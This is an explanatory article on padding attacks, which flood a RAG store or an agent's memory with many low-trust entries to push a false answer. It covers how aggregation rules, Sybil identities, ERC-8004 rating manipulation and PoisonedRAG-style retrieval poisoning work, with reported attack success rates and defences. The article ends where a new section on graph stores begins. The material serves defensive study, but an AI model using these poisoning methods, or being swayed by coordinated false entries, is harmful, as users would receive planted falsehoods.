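# Knowledge-base padding attacks and the defences against them

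## What is a padding attack on a knowledge store?

In a padding attack, an attacker adds many low-trust entries to the information an automated system draws on, in order to change what the system concludes. Each entry has little influence on its own, so the attacker relies on their number. The usual targets are language models that look things up before they answer, and AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks) that keep a memory between sessions.

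Suppose a company has such an agent to help its programmers. Four reliable records in its memory, perhaps two configuration files and two notes by the engineers who run the servers, say that the company's database is PostgreSQL. An attacker then gets fifty short web pages into the same memory, each saying that the company has moved to MongoDB, another database. Anyone who checked where the pages came from would trust the engineers instead. But if the agent accepts whichever claim appears in more records, it will choose MongoDB, and the next programmer who asks will get code for a database the company doesn't run. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, simulated a similar case, in which a simple majority count still gave the right answer with three false entries but not with ten.

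### From the store to the answer

A knowledge store is the collection that a system draws on. It can be a body of documents, a database of facts, a knowledge graph (facts held as a network of linked items) or the notes an agent keeps for itself. Document stores usually split their text into passages of around a hundred words, and may hold millions of them. A language model can't read them all for every question, so a retriever scores the passages for relevance and passes on the k best, known as the top-k. In experiments, k is typically five or ten. The reader is the language model that writes an answer from those passages. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

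The aggregation rule is whatever turns several pieces of evidence into one answer. It can be explicit, such as a sum of scores, a mean or a vote. In a plain RAG system it is implicit, because the passages go into the prompt together and the language model resolves any disagreement between them in a way that no designer specified.

The volume of entries can affect the stored score, the choice of the top-k or the reader's judgement, and the fifty MongoDB pages have a different effect at each point. Some systems store a confidence score or tally for every fact and update it whenever an entry arrives. In those systems, all fifty pages count, and they distort the score before anyone asks a question.

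If the top-k has five places, at most five of the fifty pages can reach the reader, but five are enough to shut out all four reliable records. A much smaller batch would have worked nearly as well. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) studies attacks in which three injected passages compete for five places, and three is already a majority. The "many" in the definition is therefore relative to what the reader sees, and the number may be negligible compared with the size of the store.

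A language model may also retrieve passages from both sides, say three false ones and two true ones. A careful person would ask whether the three that agree have the same author. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), a study of how language models weigh retrieved evidence, found that they tend to prefer one claim paraphrased several times to evidence from independent sources. If that holds generally, an attacker can sway a model without any good evidence by repeating a false claim in different words.

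### What the attacker can and cannot do

In a padding attack, the attacker can add entries with any wording, but cannot edit or delete existing entries, change the model, or raise the trust tier of the channel the new entries arrive through. A trust tier is the level of trust a system gives an entry based on its source. For example, the company's configuration files might be in a high tier and scraped web pages in a low one. Many systems have no tiers, and for those "low-trust" describes how a sensible person would rate the source. The injected entries that support the same false claim form a coalition.

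Published threat models mostly agree on this core but differ in the details. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) let the attacker insert passages and query the system from outside, but not modify existing passages. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the attacker writes the injected text but does not control the retriever or the reader. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026), which deals with conflicting claims inside a database, assumes an attacker who is stronger in one respect because they know the true value and can pick the most confusing falsehood.

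A separate test in *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* also lets the attacker lie about confidence. The forged entries have a self-reported confidence of 0.95 to 1.0, while the honest measurement they contradict has 0.5 to 0.9. This seems the right assumption, since anyone who writes an entry can also write "confirmed" in it. The attacker in this test still cannot pass off an inference as a measurement, and the defence depends on that restriction.

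The fixed trust tier is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. An attacker may get a web page into a tool the agent trusts, and the agent may then store the tool's output under the tool's high tier. A system that allows this laundering loses the protection its tiers should provide.

### Many names for one party

A system might count sources instead of entries, so that fifty pages from one site get one vote. To get fifty votes, an attacker then needs fifty apparent sources. Multiple apparent sources controlled by one party are called Sybil identities. The term goes back to Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks. Such networks use redundancy to protect themselves from faulty or hostile machines, but redundancy gives little protection when one machine can pose as a large part of the network. One remedy is a trusted agency that certifies identities.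 Douceur showed that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme, unrealistic assumptions.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the argument to AI agents that look up one another's reputation before doing business. One agent registers extra identities that vouch for it, and a newcomer who checks its record sees what look like many satisfied partners. This is a design flaw, because the reputation system treats the number of endorsers as a sign of trust but cannot trace them to a single owner. Reid and colleagues also cite security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. That average of nearly ninety agents per person shows how easy it is to create identities, but it does not show that their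 owners meant any harm.

Giving newcomers little weight offers only limited protection. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents write to. Every new identity starts at a minimum weight *w*<sub>min</sub>, so the combined gain from *m* false identities is at most proportional to *m* · *w*<sub>min</sub>. This limits what each identity adds but not the total, because agents are so easy to create that *m* can be as large as the attacker likes. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges this and calls for further measures, such as rate limits.

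Many document stores don't track authors, so each passage functions as a separate identity. This is presumably why Lee and Kim call the injected texts themselves sybils.

### Neighbouring attacks

A padding attack uses many documents, unlike an attack that relies on a single persuasive false one. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues set out to build a single-document attack, and they count the need for multiple documents as a weakness of earlier attacks because it makes them easier to notice. A defence that accepts a claim only when several sources agree will stop a lone false document, however well written, but a padding attack supplies the agreeing sources.

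A padding entry states a false claim in ordinary prose, so a filter that looks for commands won't detect it. This differs from hiding instructions to the model in a document, which is usually known as indirect prompt injection. A padding attack on a live store ends when someone deletes the entries and corrects any scores they distorted, whereas poisoning training data alters the model's weights, so the effect remains after the text is removed. The same material could be used for both attacks. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of sites that copy articles across hundreds of domains, apparently for the crawlers that gather training data. A search tool could also retrieve those pages today.

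All of these attacks work better when a system treats the store's contents as fact. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues tested this in *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), using a knowledge graph of about 42 million nodes that describes a large body of software. They added three function nodes, including one for a safety check that does not exist in the code. Before the change, an agent could not confirm that the software had any protection against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through user input. Afterwards, it concluded that the risk appeared to be under control. The researchers also put the question in yes-or-no form to nine models, which used a tool that returned the planted records. The models accepted the false claim in all 269 valid trials.

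That figure includes six answers from one model that the raters had first classed as mixed, and it depends a good deal on how the question was asked. When the researchers asked three of the models for an open-ended security analysis instead, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%. This was also not a padding attack, because three nodes were enough and the attacker in that threat model can also edit existing records. The number of false nodes did matter in one side experiment, where the false data arrived as plain text in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the claim in none of its trials with one false node, in 53% with three and in 80% with five, although the increase from three to five was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

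### The names in use

"Padding attack" is a descriptive name that no research paper seems to have established as a term. In work on encrypted databases, padding is instead a defence. *ShieldDB* (2020) adds bogus entries to a database so that someone watching the server can't identify a keyword by its access pattern.

The names researchers use overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. Lee and Kim use "polymorphic sybil poisoning" for attacks whose passages must be worded differently enough to pass a near-duplicate filter. Li and colleagues' "coordinated retrieval poisoning" also covers differently worded passages that support one claim, but they emphasise how the passages appear together in the top-k. Singh describes a "volumetric flood" of an agent's memory, and *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* uses the term "context stuffing". Schroeder and colleagues use "synthetic consensus"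 for a similar mechanism in a different setting, where swarms of AI-run accounts mislead citizens on social media and there is no retriever.

### Two measures, and why a defence needs both

The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when nobody has injected anything. The figures below are invented.

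| System | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 60% |
| Refuses every question | 0% | 0% |
| Removes suspicious passages | 70% | 15% |

A defence should be judged on both attack success and clean accuracy, because a system that refuses every question would score perfectly on the first, and having no defence would look best on the second. The filter in the last row loses ten correct answers in every hundred ordinary questions and prevents forty-five planted answers in every hundred attacked ones. If a planted answer is no worse than a lost correct one, the filter does more good than harm once attackers target more than about 18% of questions. If a planted answer does ten times the harm, that threshold falls to about 2%.

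Reported rates also depend on which questions are counted. Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions, the retriever returns at least one injected passage for 50 of them, and the system gives the planted answer on 30 of those. The attack success rate is 30%, while the exposure-conditional rate, which counts only the questions where an injected passage was retrieved, is 60%. Both are legitimate, but comparing one paper's plain rate with another's conditional rate means very little.

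Even together, the two measures don't separate refusals from other wrong answers. The difference is large for users, since a refusal at least signals that something is wrong. Lee and Kim therefore sort answers into four groups: correct, the attacker's, a refusal, or some other wrong answer. In one test they fixed the ten passages that each model saw, six of which were injected. Two models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, gave the attacker's answer almost equally often, at 21.2% and 21.0%. But Qwen refused 36.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for GPT-OSS, which more often gave some other wrong answer, partly because a length limit cut its output short.

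Lee and Kim also stress that refusals and stray answers together made up 47 to 66% of outputs when the injected passages had to compete for retrieval. The attack can't have caused most of that, because in their results the combined share was even higher before the attack for every reader. Hard questions and strict marking probably explain it better than poisoning does.

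## Why does adding weak evidence raise an aggregate score?

The number of entries an attacker needs depends on the aggregation rule. In the database example, suppose the system gives each of the four PostgreSQL records a trust of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each MongoDB page a trust of 0.2. With these illustrative values, we can work out how many pages it takes under each rule for MongoDB to score strictly higher than PostgreSQL.

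### Adding up trust

A simple rule scores a claim by adding up the trust *t* of every entry that supports it (Σ*t*). Five pages with a trust of 0.2 each total 1.0, which outweighs a single record at 0.9. Four such records total 3.6, so eighteen pages tie with them and nineteen outweigh them. A majority vote ignores trust and gives every entry one vote, so five pages beat four records.

Dividing by the total trust does not change which claim wins, because both claims have the same denominator. A trust-weighted mean gives each entry a value *x*, which is 1 if the entry supports MongoDB and 0 if it supports PostgreSQL, and then computes Σ*tx*/Σ*t*. The result is MongoDB's share of all the trust, and the answer flips when that share passes one half. With eighteen pages the share is 3.6/7.2, exactly half, so the attacker again needs nineteen, even though the mean is confined between 0 and 1.

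Noisy-OR produces a score that looks more like a probability. It assumes that each entry independently establishes the claim with probability *t*. The chance that every entry fails is then ∏(1 − *t*), so the claim's score is 1 − ∏(1 − *t*). One page at 0.2 scores 0.2, two score 0.36, and eleven score 0.914, which is more than one record at 0.9. Four records at 0.9 score 0.9999, and at least forty-two pages are needed to exceed that. *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023), which covers rules for predicting missing facts, proves that noisy-OR gives the true probability if the rules are mutually independent. It also warns that the formula may not be the best choice when rules are partly redundant, as they often are when a system learns millions of them from data.

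*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses noisy-OR in an agent memory called BeliefMem, which keeps several candidate conclusions for each fact. New supporting evidence raises a candidate's score, which is capped at 0.99. The cap prevents false certainty, but a cap like this also helps a padding attacker. Two records at 0.9 already reach 0.99, so a third and fourth add nothing, and the attacker can match that score with twenty-one pages at 0.2.

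BeliefMem's treatment of contradictions is a bigger weakness. When an observation supports a different conclusion, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25, however well supported it was, while a new conclusion starts at 0.7 to 0.9. These rules imply that a single contradicting entry can give a false claim the highest score until honest evidence reverses it. Liao and colleagues tested recovery by planting false conclusions and then supplying a mix of valid and noisy observations. BeliefMem corrected the errors almost twice as often as a memory that stores one conclusion per fact. However, random noise is easier to recover from than an attacker who keeps adding entries for the same claim.

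### Rules that one entry can flip

Under last-write-wins, the system keeps the newest value, so an attacker needs only one page, provided it arrives last. When Singh simulated this rule, one false entry succeeded in all 400 trials. Designers still have a reason to use it, because it barely affects ordinary accuracy. When Singh replaced a Bayesian memory update with last-write-wins on 385 questions about long conversations, the word-overlap score fell only from 36.8 to 36.3. Those conversations rarely contain conflicting claims of different reliability, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem.

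A system that ranks entries by stated confidence selects the claim with the highest figure, so a single page whose text claims certainty can outrank all the others. A language model can also derive the confidence figure from wording by rating how sure each statement sounds. Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, and a model used this way gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions. Because Singh wrote both the statements and the rating instructions, the result shows that an attacker can forge the confidence signal, but not how often a real attack would work.

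Taking the highest score is much safer if the system sets trust according to the source, because fifty pages at 0.2 still score 0.2. But this method also ignores honest corroboration, so ten independent sources that agree score no higher than the most trusted one alone.

### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule offers a more principled way to reward corroboration. Suppose a claim is either true or false, and a source is right with probability *r*. The source asserts the claim with probability *r* if it is true and 1 − *r* if it is false. Each assertion multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by the ratio of these probabilities, *r*/(1 − *r*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

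new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(*r*/(1 − *r*))

If the company can only have PostgreSQL or MongoDB, a record at 0.9 adds ln 9, or about 2.20, in favour of PostgreSQL, so the four records add 8.79. A page at 0.6 adds only 0.405 in favour of MongoDB, but twenty-two of them add 8.92, which outweighs the four records.

A source at 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so it adds ln 1 = 0 however many pages it supplies. Below 0.5 the contribution is negative. A page at 0.2 contributes −1.39, so fifty such pages would strengthen the case for PostgreSQL. This is correct for a source that is usually wrong, but "low trust" generally means that nobody knows who wrote the page. A minimum contribution of zero would be better, because otherwise an attacker could discredit a true claim by repeating it through a distrusted channel.

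Singh's simulation of a Bayesian memory agrees with the formula. False entries from a channel with a fixed trust of 0.5 or less never changed the belief, but the protection failed above about 0.55. Trust values between 0.5 and 0.55 are also unsafe, because the trust each false page needs falls as the number of pages grows. To outweigh four records at 0.9, fifty pages need a trust of about 0.544 each, but five hundred need only 0.504.

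The neutral point moves when there are more than two possible values. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, derive the general formula for merging conflicting data from many sources. They assume one true value and *n* false ones. A source with accuracy *A* gives the true value with probability *A* and any particular false value with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Its contribution is therefore

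ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*))

which is zero when *A* = 1/(1 + *n*). With two possible values the neutral point is 0.5, but with ten it is 0.1. If the company could be using any of ten databases, a page at 0.2 adds 0.81 in favour of MongoDB, where it previously counted against it. A record at 0.9 adds 4.39, and twenty-two pages again outweigh four records.

It makes sense for weak evidence to raise the score when the sources are independent. With ten options, even a source that is right one time in five picks the true value more often than any particular false one, so agreement between several such sources is evidence for the value they share. This doesn't hold when one party has chosen the same false value for all of them.

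A trust limit of 0.5 is safe only when there are two candidates, as there were in Singh's attack, which compared one false value with one true value. The memory adds a candidate whenever a new value arrives and spreads the probability of error over the alternatives, so its neutral point should fall as the list grows. A designer who relies on the limit therefore also needs to control the number of candidates.

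The table gives the number of false entries needed to flip each rule. False entries have a trust of 0.2 except where stated.

| Aggregation rule | Against one record at 0.9 | Against four records at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 1 | 1 |
| Highest stated confidence, if forged | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 5 |
| Sum of trust, or trust-weighted mean | 5 | 19 |
| Noisy-OR, without a ceiling | 11 | 42 |
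| Bayesian, two values, false entries at 0.6 | 6 | 22 |
| Bayesian, ten values | 6 | 22 |
| Bayesian, two values | never | never |

### The independence assumption

All the rules that reward volume wrongly treat coordinated entries as independent. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows why this assumption is attractive. If a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each member is independently more likely than not to be right, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a group of 101 about 98%.

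The theorem requires the votes to be independent once we fix the state of the world, which here is the database the company really uses. The book chapter *Independence Revisited* points out that a lack of communication between voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the condition holds only if the state of the world is the latest common cause of the votes. Jurors in a trial have a later one, the body of evidence they all see, and if that evidence is misleading, adding jurors won't correct for it. The same problem affects the fifty MongoDB pages, because their latest common cause is the attacker.

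Ordinary copying does similar damage without malice. Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources list where five researchers work. A majority vote among the three independent sources gets four researchers right and ties on the fifth. The other two sources copied from the least accurate of the three, and one added another error. With their votes included, the majority is wrong about three of the five.

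In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) measured how copies affect confidence. A small language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue. A naive aggregator combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94.0% of the time with one estimate per company, but only 26.3% of the time with thirty-two estimates from the same memo. Shared origin caused the drop, because sixteen estimates from one memo gave 40.0%, while sixteen estimates from sixteen separate memos gave 92.7%.

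There is a standard correction for this. If the errors of *k* reports have correlation *ρ* with one another, the reports are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Fifty reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth slightly less than two, and no number of them is worth more than two. Perfect copies are worth one. Bara shows that the formula is exact when the errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, but not in general. A coalition's errors are about as correlated as errors can be, since every page is wrong in the same way, so fifty pages should count as roughly one. Even that one may deserve no weight, because the formula discounts repetition and doesn't make a dishonest source honest.

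Padding attacks exploit the difficulty of knowing *ρ*. Suppose two reports agree, and each is right with probability *p*. If the second is a copy of the first, the claim has probability *p*. If the two are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, it has probability *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). For *p* = 0.7, the two probabilities are 0.700 and about 0.845. Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports' content and reliability can be right in both cases. At *p* = 0.7, any such rule is off by at least 0.072 in one of them.

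Counting every source once avoids the attack but discards some real evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using puzzles in which two sources each give three reports and every report is right 65% of the time. When the errors within a source are independent, three agreeing reports should count as three. They should count as 1.70 reports when the errors have a correlation of 0.3, as 1.27 at 0.6, and as one only at a correlation of 1.

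Shao and colleagues also told four language models to count each source once. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 puzzles, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, also did worse with the instruction when errors were independent, but it did better when the reports were copies. The best rule therefore depends on where the entries came from, even when nobody is attacking.

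### How much bad data can a rule tolerate?

Robust statistics measures this problem with an estimate's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that someone must corrupt to move the estimate as far as they like. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one extreme enough value can move it anywhere, however many uncorrupted values there are. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest values before averaging, has a breakdown point of about 20% if it discards 20% at each end, and the median has one of 50%.

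These guarantees work well against faulty sensors or a few dishonest members of a fixed group. In a padding attack, however, the attacker chooses what fraction of the entries are false. Adding *M* false entries to *N* honest ones makes that fraction *M*/(*N* + *M*), and the attacker can keep increasing *M*. With 100 honest ratings, 26 false ones exceed the limit of the 20% trimmed mean, and 101 give the attacker full control of the median.

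For a yes-or-no claim, the median gives no extra protection. If each entry has the value 0 or 1, the median is the majority vote, so five pages win because they outnumber four records. A larger store doesn't help either if the additional entries are about other subjects. Even a million genuine entries of that kind have no bearing on which database the company uses, so only the attacker's share of the entries on that question matters.

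### One rating that moves the mean

The mean's zero breakdown point allows an attack by magnitude, in which one extreme entry shifts the score as much as many moderate ones would. ERC-8004, a system for rating AI agents, shows how this differs from an attack by volume. The protocol, introduced on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets agents register in a public directory and lets their clients leave feedback. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected more than 150,000 feedback records from Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to mid-May 2026.

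The rating field accepts any number up to 10³⁸ in either direction. This was deliberate, since the protocol's designers wanted the field to hold anything from a score out of 100 to revenue in dollars. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants the mean to be *τ*. The existing ratings add up to *nm*, and after one more rating *v* the total has to be (*n* + 1)*τ*. The attacker therefore submits

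*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to zero. The size of the rating needed grows with the number of existing ratings, but it would reach the field's limit only after about 10³⁷ ratings.

Restricting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 stops this attack, but the attacker can go back to volume. With a maximum rating of *v*<sub>max</sub>, the number of top ratings needed to raise the mean from *m* to *τ* is

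*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(*v*<sub>max</sub> − *τ*)

rounded up. An agent with ten ratings and a mean of 80 would need ten ratings of 100 to reach 90. Most agents in the study needed far fewer. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, one more top rating took the median agent to 90, and five or fewer were enough for 68 to 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain. One record typically cost $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

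The ERC-8004 registry returns an agent's mean score over whichever reviewers the user selects, rather than storing an official score. The specification warns that an unfiltered mean is open to Sybil attacks, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-rating services meant to guide the selection did not yet exist. Users also had little other evidence to guide them, since at least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task.

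Xiong and colleagues looked for coordination by tracing which account had first funded each reviewer. They flagged reviewers who shared a funder, which came to 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A common funder doesn't prove a common owner, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents. The flagged reviewers had written 41.4% of the usable ratings on Ethereum, 96.3% on BNB Smart Chain and 92.6% on Base. If the flags are mostly right, switching from the mean to the median would not have been enough on BNB Smart Chain or Base, because the median is reliable only when fewer than half the ratings are false. Removing the flagged ratings would leave 86.8% of rated agents on Base with no ratings.

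### Capping a source or a tier

Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed mean together with limits on how much each reviewer, and each group of reviewers with a common funder, can contribute. They found one reviewer on Base who had left 1,181 records for the same agent. Unlike a robust average, a limit on total contribution stops extra entries from adding anything beyond a certain point.

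Suppose the system adds up trust but lets all web pages together contribute at most 0.8 to any claim. Fifty MongoDB pages then score 0.8, and adding more doesn't raise the score, so a single record at 0.9 outweighs them. If the cap were 1.0, five pages could outweigh one record, though no number of pages could outweigh all four records. The cap therefore has to be lower than the score of the weakest trusted evidence it is meant to protect.

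A cap works the same way with Bayesian log-odds. If web pages together can add at most 2.0, twenty-two pages at 0.6 contribute 2.0 instead of 8.92, and one record at 0.9, which contributes 2.20, outweighs them. But caps on separate channels add up. An attacker who can write to both the web and a chat channel, each capped at 2.0, can contribute 4.0, which beats one record at 0.9 but not two.

Capping each source is weaker than capping a whole tier. If every website can contribute at most 0.2, fifty pages on one site together score 0.2, but one page on each of nineteen sites still outweighs the four records. A cap on the whole tier works regardless of how many sites the attacker controls, as long as the system assigns the attacker's pages to the right tier.

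Any cap tight enough to stop padding will sometimes suppress the truth. Suppose the company has moved to MongoDB, and twenty-two programmers mention it independently in a low-trust chat channel before anyone updates the four official records. If each message has a reliability of 0.6, uncapped Bayesian updating gives the right answer and the cap of 2.0 gives the wrong one. An attacker could post the same twenty-two messages, and the system could not reliably distinguish the two cases from the text alone.

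## How do a few injected passages become most of what the model reads?

A cap on web pages limits how much they can add to a score, but a plain RAG system has no explicit score to cap. Its answer depends on which passages the reader model gets, and a retriever normally picks those by relevance to the question, regardless of who wrote them. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that an attacker may therefore get a page into the top-k by making it resemble the question.

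Many retrievers measure relevance with vectors. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the question and every passage into lists of several hundred numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The score of a passage *p* for a question *q* is

*S*(*q*, *p*) = sim(*f*<sub>Q</sub>(*q*), *f*<sub>T</sub>(*p*))

where *f*<sub>Q</sub> and *f*<sub>T</sub> are the encoders for questions and passages, and sim is a measure of how close two vectors are. A passage reaches the reader if fewer than *k* others score higher, so passages about other subjects don't compete, however many there are.

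### Three passages among millions

Imagine that the company's store holds 2.7 million passages and an attacker adds three about the supposed move to MongoDB, or about one in every 900,000. A programmer asks which database the company uses, and the retriever returns the five highest-scoring passages. The scores below are invented.

| Rank | Passage | Database | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web page | MongoDB | 0.88 |
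| 2 | Web page | MongoDB | 0.86 |
| 3 | Engineer's note | PostgreSQL | 0.83 |
| 4 | Web page | MongoDB | 0.81 |
| 5 | Engineer's note | PostgreSQL | 0.77 |
| 6 | Configuration file | PostgreSQL | 0.58 |
| 7 | Configuration file | PostgreSQL | 0.55 |

The two configuration files are the best evidence in the store, but neither reaches the reader. They contain settings rather than sentences, and nobody wrote them to answer a question, whereas the attacker can write every page to answer a particular question.

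Occupancy, written *m*<sub>k</sub>, is the number of the *k* retrieved passages that the attacker wrote. Here it is three out of five, so the attacker's passages make up a negligible share of the store but 60% of what the model reads. Li and colleagues call this retrieval concentration. They call a question exposed if *m*<sub>k</sub> is at least 1, and say the attacker has an adversarial majority if *m*<sub>k</sub> is more than half of *k*.

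### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack that most later work builds on. For each target question, the attacker chose a wrong answer and added five passages to the store. The attacker couldn't read the store or query the language model, and in the harder setting had no access to the retriever either. One store, from the Natural Questions dataset of real search queries, held 2,681,468 genuine passages. With this store, in the harder setting, the system gave the planted answer to 97% of the target questions. Most of the main results, across three datasets and eight language models, were above 90%.

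Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for an effective passage. The retriever has to select it, and the model has to produce the planted answer when that passage is its only context. These conditions can conflict. In their tests, a bare copy of the question always reached the top five, but it led to the planted answer only 3% of the time because it didn't contain that answer.

When the attack succeeded 97% of the time, the model usually had only injected passages to read, so false evidence rarely had to outweigh true evidence. The attacker added five passages, the system retrieved five, and about 96% of the retrieved passages were injected. When the system retrieved fifty passages, about a tenth were injected, and the attack still succeeded 41% of the time in one test.

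Later attacks need fewer passages. *DenialRAG* (2026) reports that a single injected passage succeeded in 87 to 93% of cases with Mistral-7B as the reader, and that adding more genuine passages around it made no difference. But the experiment always gave the reader the injected passage, so it did not measure how often a retriever would select that passage.

Some high success rates also come from very small stores. *ToxicRAG* (2026), another single-passage attack, draws on the same collection of 2.68 million passages, but its main test indexed only 115 to 127 of them for 100 questions. That left roughly one genuine passage per question to compete with the injected one. A separate experiment added background documents, but headline figures are still hard to compare without knowing the size of the store.

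### How often do all three get in?

Li and colleagues measured occupancy directly, as groundwork for a detector called CoordGuard. They ran retrieval on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions with four random seeds, which gave 4,000 attacked cases. For each question, a language model chose a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short, differently worded passages supporting it. BM25, a keyword-matching method, selected fifty genuine passages, and the researchers added the three injected ones. Contriever, a vector-based retriever, then chose the top five from this pool. The main reader was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

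This design lets the attacker skip the keyword stage. In a second version, the researchers indexed the injected passages in the corpus, so the passages had to get through both stages. Anyone who publishes a page and waits for a system to find it also has to get through both.

| | Added to the pool | Indexed in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| At least one injected passage retrieved | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| All three retrieved | 52.9% | 19.9% |
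| Attack success on exposed questions | 57.6% | 51.3% |

An adversarial majority like the one in the worked example is therefore realistic but not usual, at least when the injected passages have to compete with the whole corpus. Across all attacked questions, exposed or not, the first version of the attack succeeded 54.7% of the time. The figures for the second version imply a rate of roughly 40%.

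The last row of the table is surprising if attack success depends on injected passages making up most of what the model reads. Among exposed questions, the share with all three injected passages fell from 56% to 26%, but attack success fell by only about six percentage points.

### The first passage does most of the damage

Comparing questions by their occupancy could mislead, because a question with little genuine evidence may be both easier to flood and easier to get wrong. Li and colleagues therefore kept the question and the genuine evidence fixed and changed only the number of injected passages. They used 510 to 530 questions for each of the four seeds.

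| Injected passages read | Attack success | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | |
| 1 | 48.4% | 42.0 |
| 2 | 54.3% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 57.8% | 3.5 |

The first passage accounts for about four fifths of the total rise. (The rate is above zero with no injected passages because the planted answers were plausible mistakes that the reader sometimes made unaided.) The reader did not behave like one that takes a majority vote, which would have been misled by three false passages but not by one or two. Defences that do rely on voting are much more sensitive to occupancy.

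An attacker who can't test the retriever doesn't know which passage will rank well. Injecting several still helps, mainly by raising the chance that at least one is retrieved.

Retrieving more passages did not help much either. With three injected passages, attack success on exposed questions was 53.1% at *k* = 3, 54.3% at *k* = 5 and 52.4% at *k* = 10. In a run with a larger pool, success was still 51.7% at *k* = 20, where the injected passages were at most 15% of the context. With *k* at 5, increasing the number of injected passages from two to five raised success only from 50.6% to 55.7%.

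The content of the extra passages made more difference. In another test, the three passages gave different evidence for the same wrong answer instead of rewording the same evidence. Success rose from 55.8% to 67.8%, a larger gain than the second and third passages together produced in the controlled test.

We can't conclude from these results that one false passage will beat any amount of good evidence, for two reasons. First, the undefended system answered only 32.8% of questions correctly before the attack, so for many questions the genuine passages probably offered no clear answer to compete with the false one. Four plain statements that the company uses PostgreSQL would be harder to outweigh. Second, the scoring favoured the attacker by counting any response that contained the planted answer as a success, even if it also contained the correct one. In a rerun of the experiment on HotpotQA,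 whose questions require information from more than one document, 21.9% of the undefended system's responses contained both.

Success rates varied more with the task than with the reader. On Natural Questions, the rate was 52.8% for both Llama-3.1-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. It was 73.5% on HotpotQA and 36.3% on a task built from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. All of these readers are small, so the figures may not hold for the largest models.

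### Does a better ranking keep them out?

A vector-based retriever encodes the question and the passage separately, which is fast but crude. A cross-encoder reads them together and can judge more precisely whether the passage answers the question. It is too slow to run on millions of passages, so systems usually use it only to rerank a shortlist. When Li and colleagues ranked their pool with a cross-encoder, attack success on exposed questions fell from 55.8% to 47.0%.

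That is a worthwhile gain from a component many systems would want anyway, but most of the attack still works. A reranker is better at recognising relevance, but a passage written to answer the question falsely is still relevant to it.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports a larger effect, with existing attacks becoming far less effective in systems that split documents into chunks and then reranked them. Splitting presumably hurts because it can separate the text that attracts the retriever from the text that carries the false claim. However, the paper also presents an attack designed for such systems that succeeds substantially more often than the earlier ones, so chunking and reranking are a less reliable defence against attackers who plan for them.

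### Stores built as graphs

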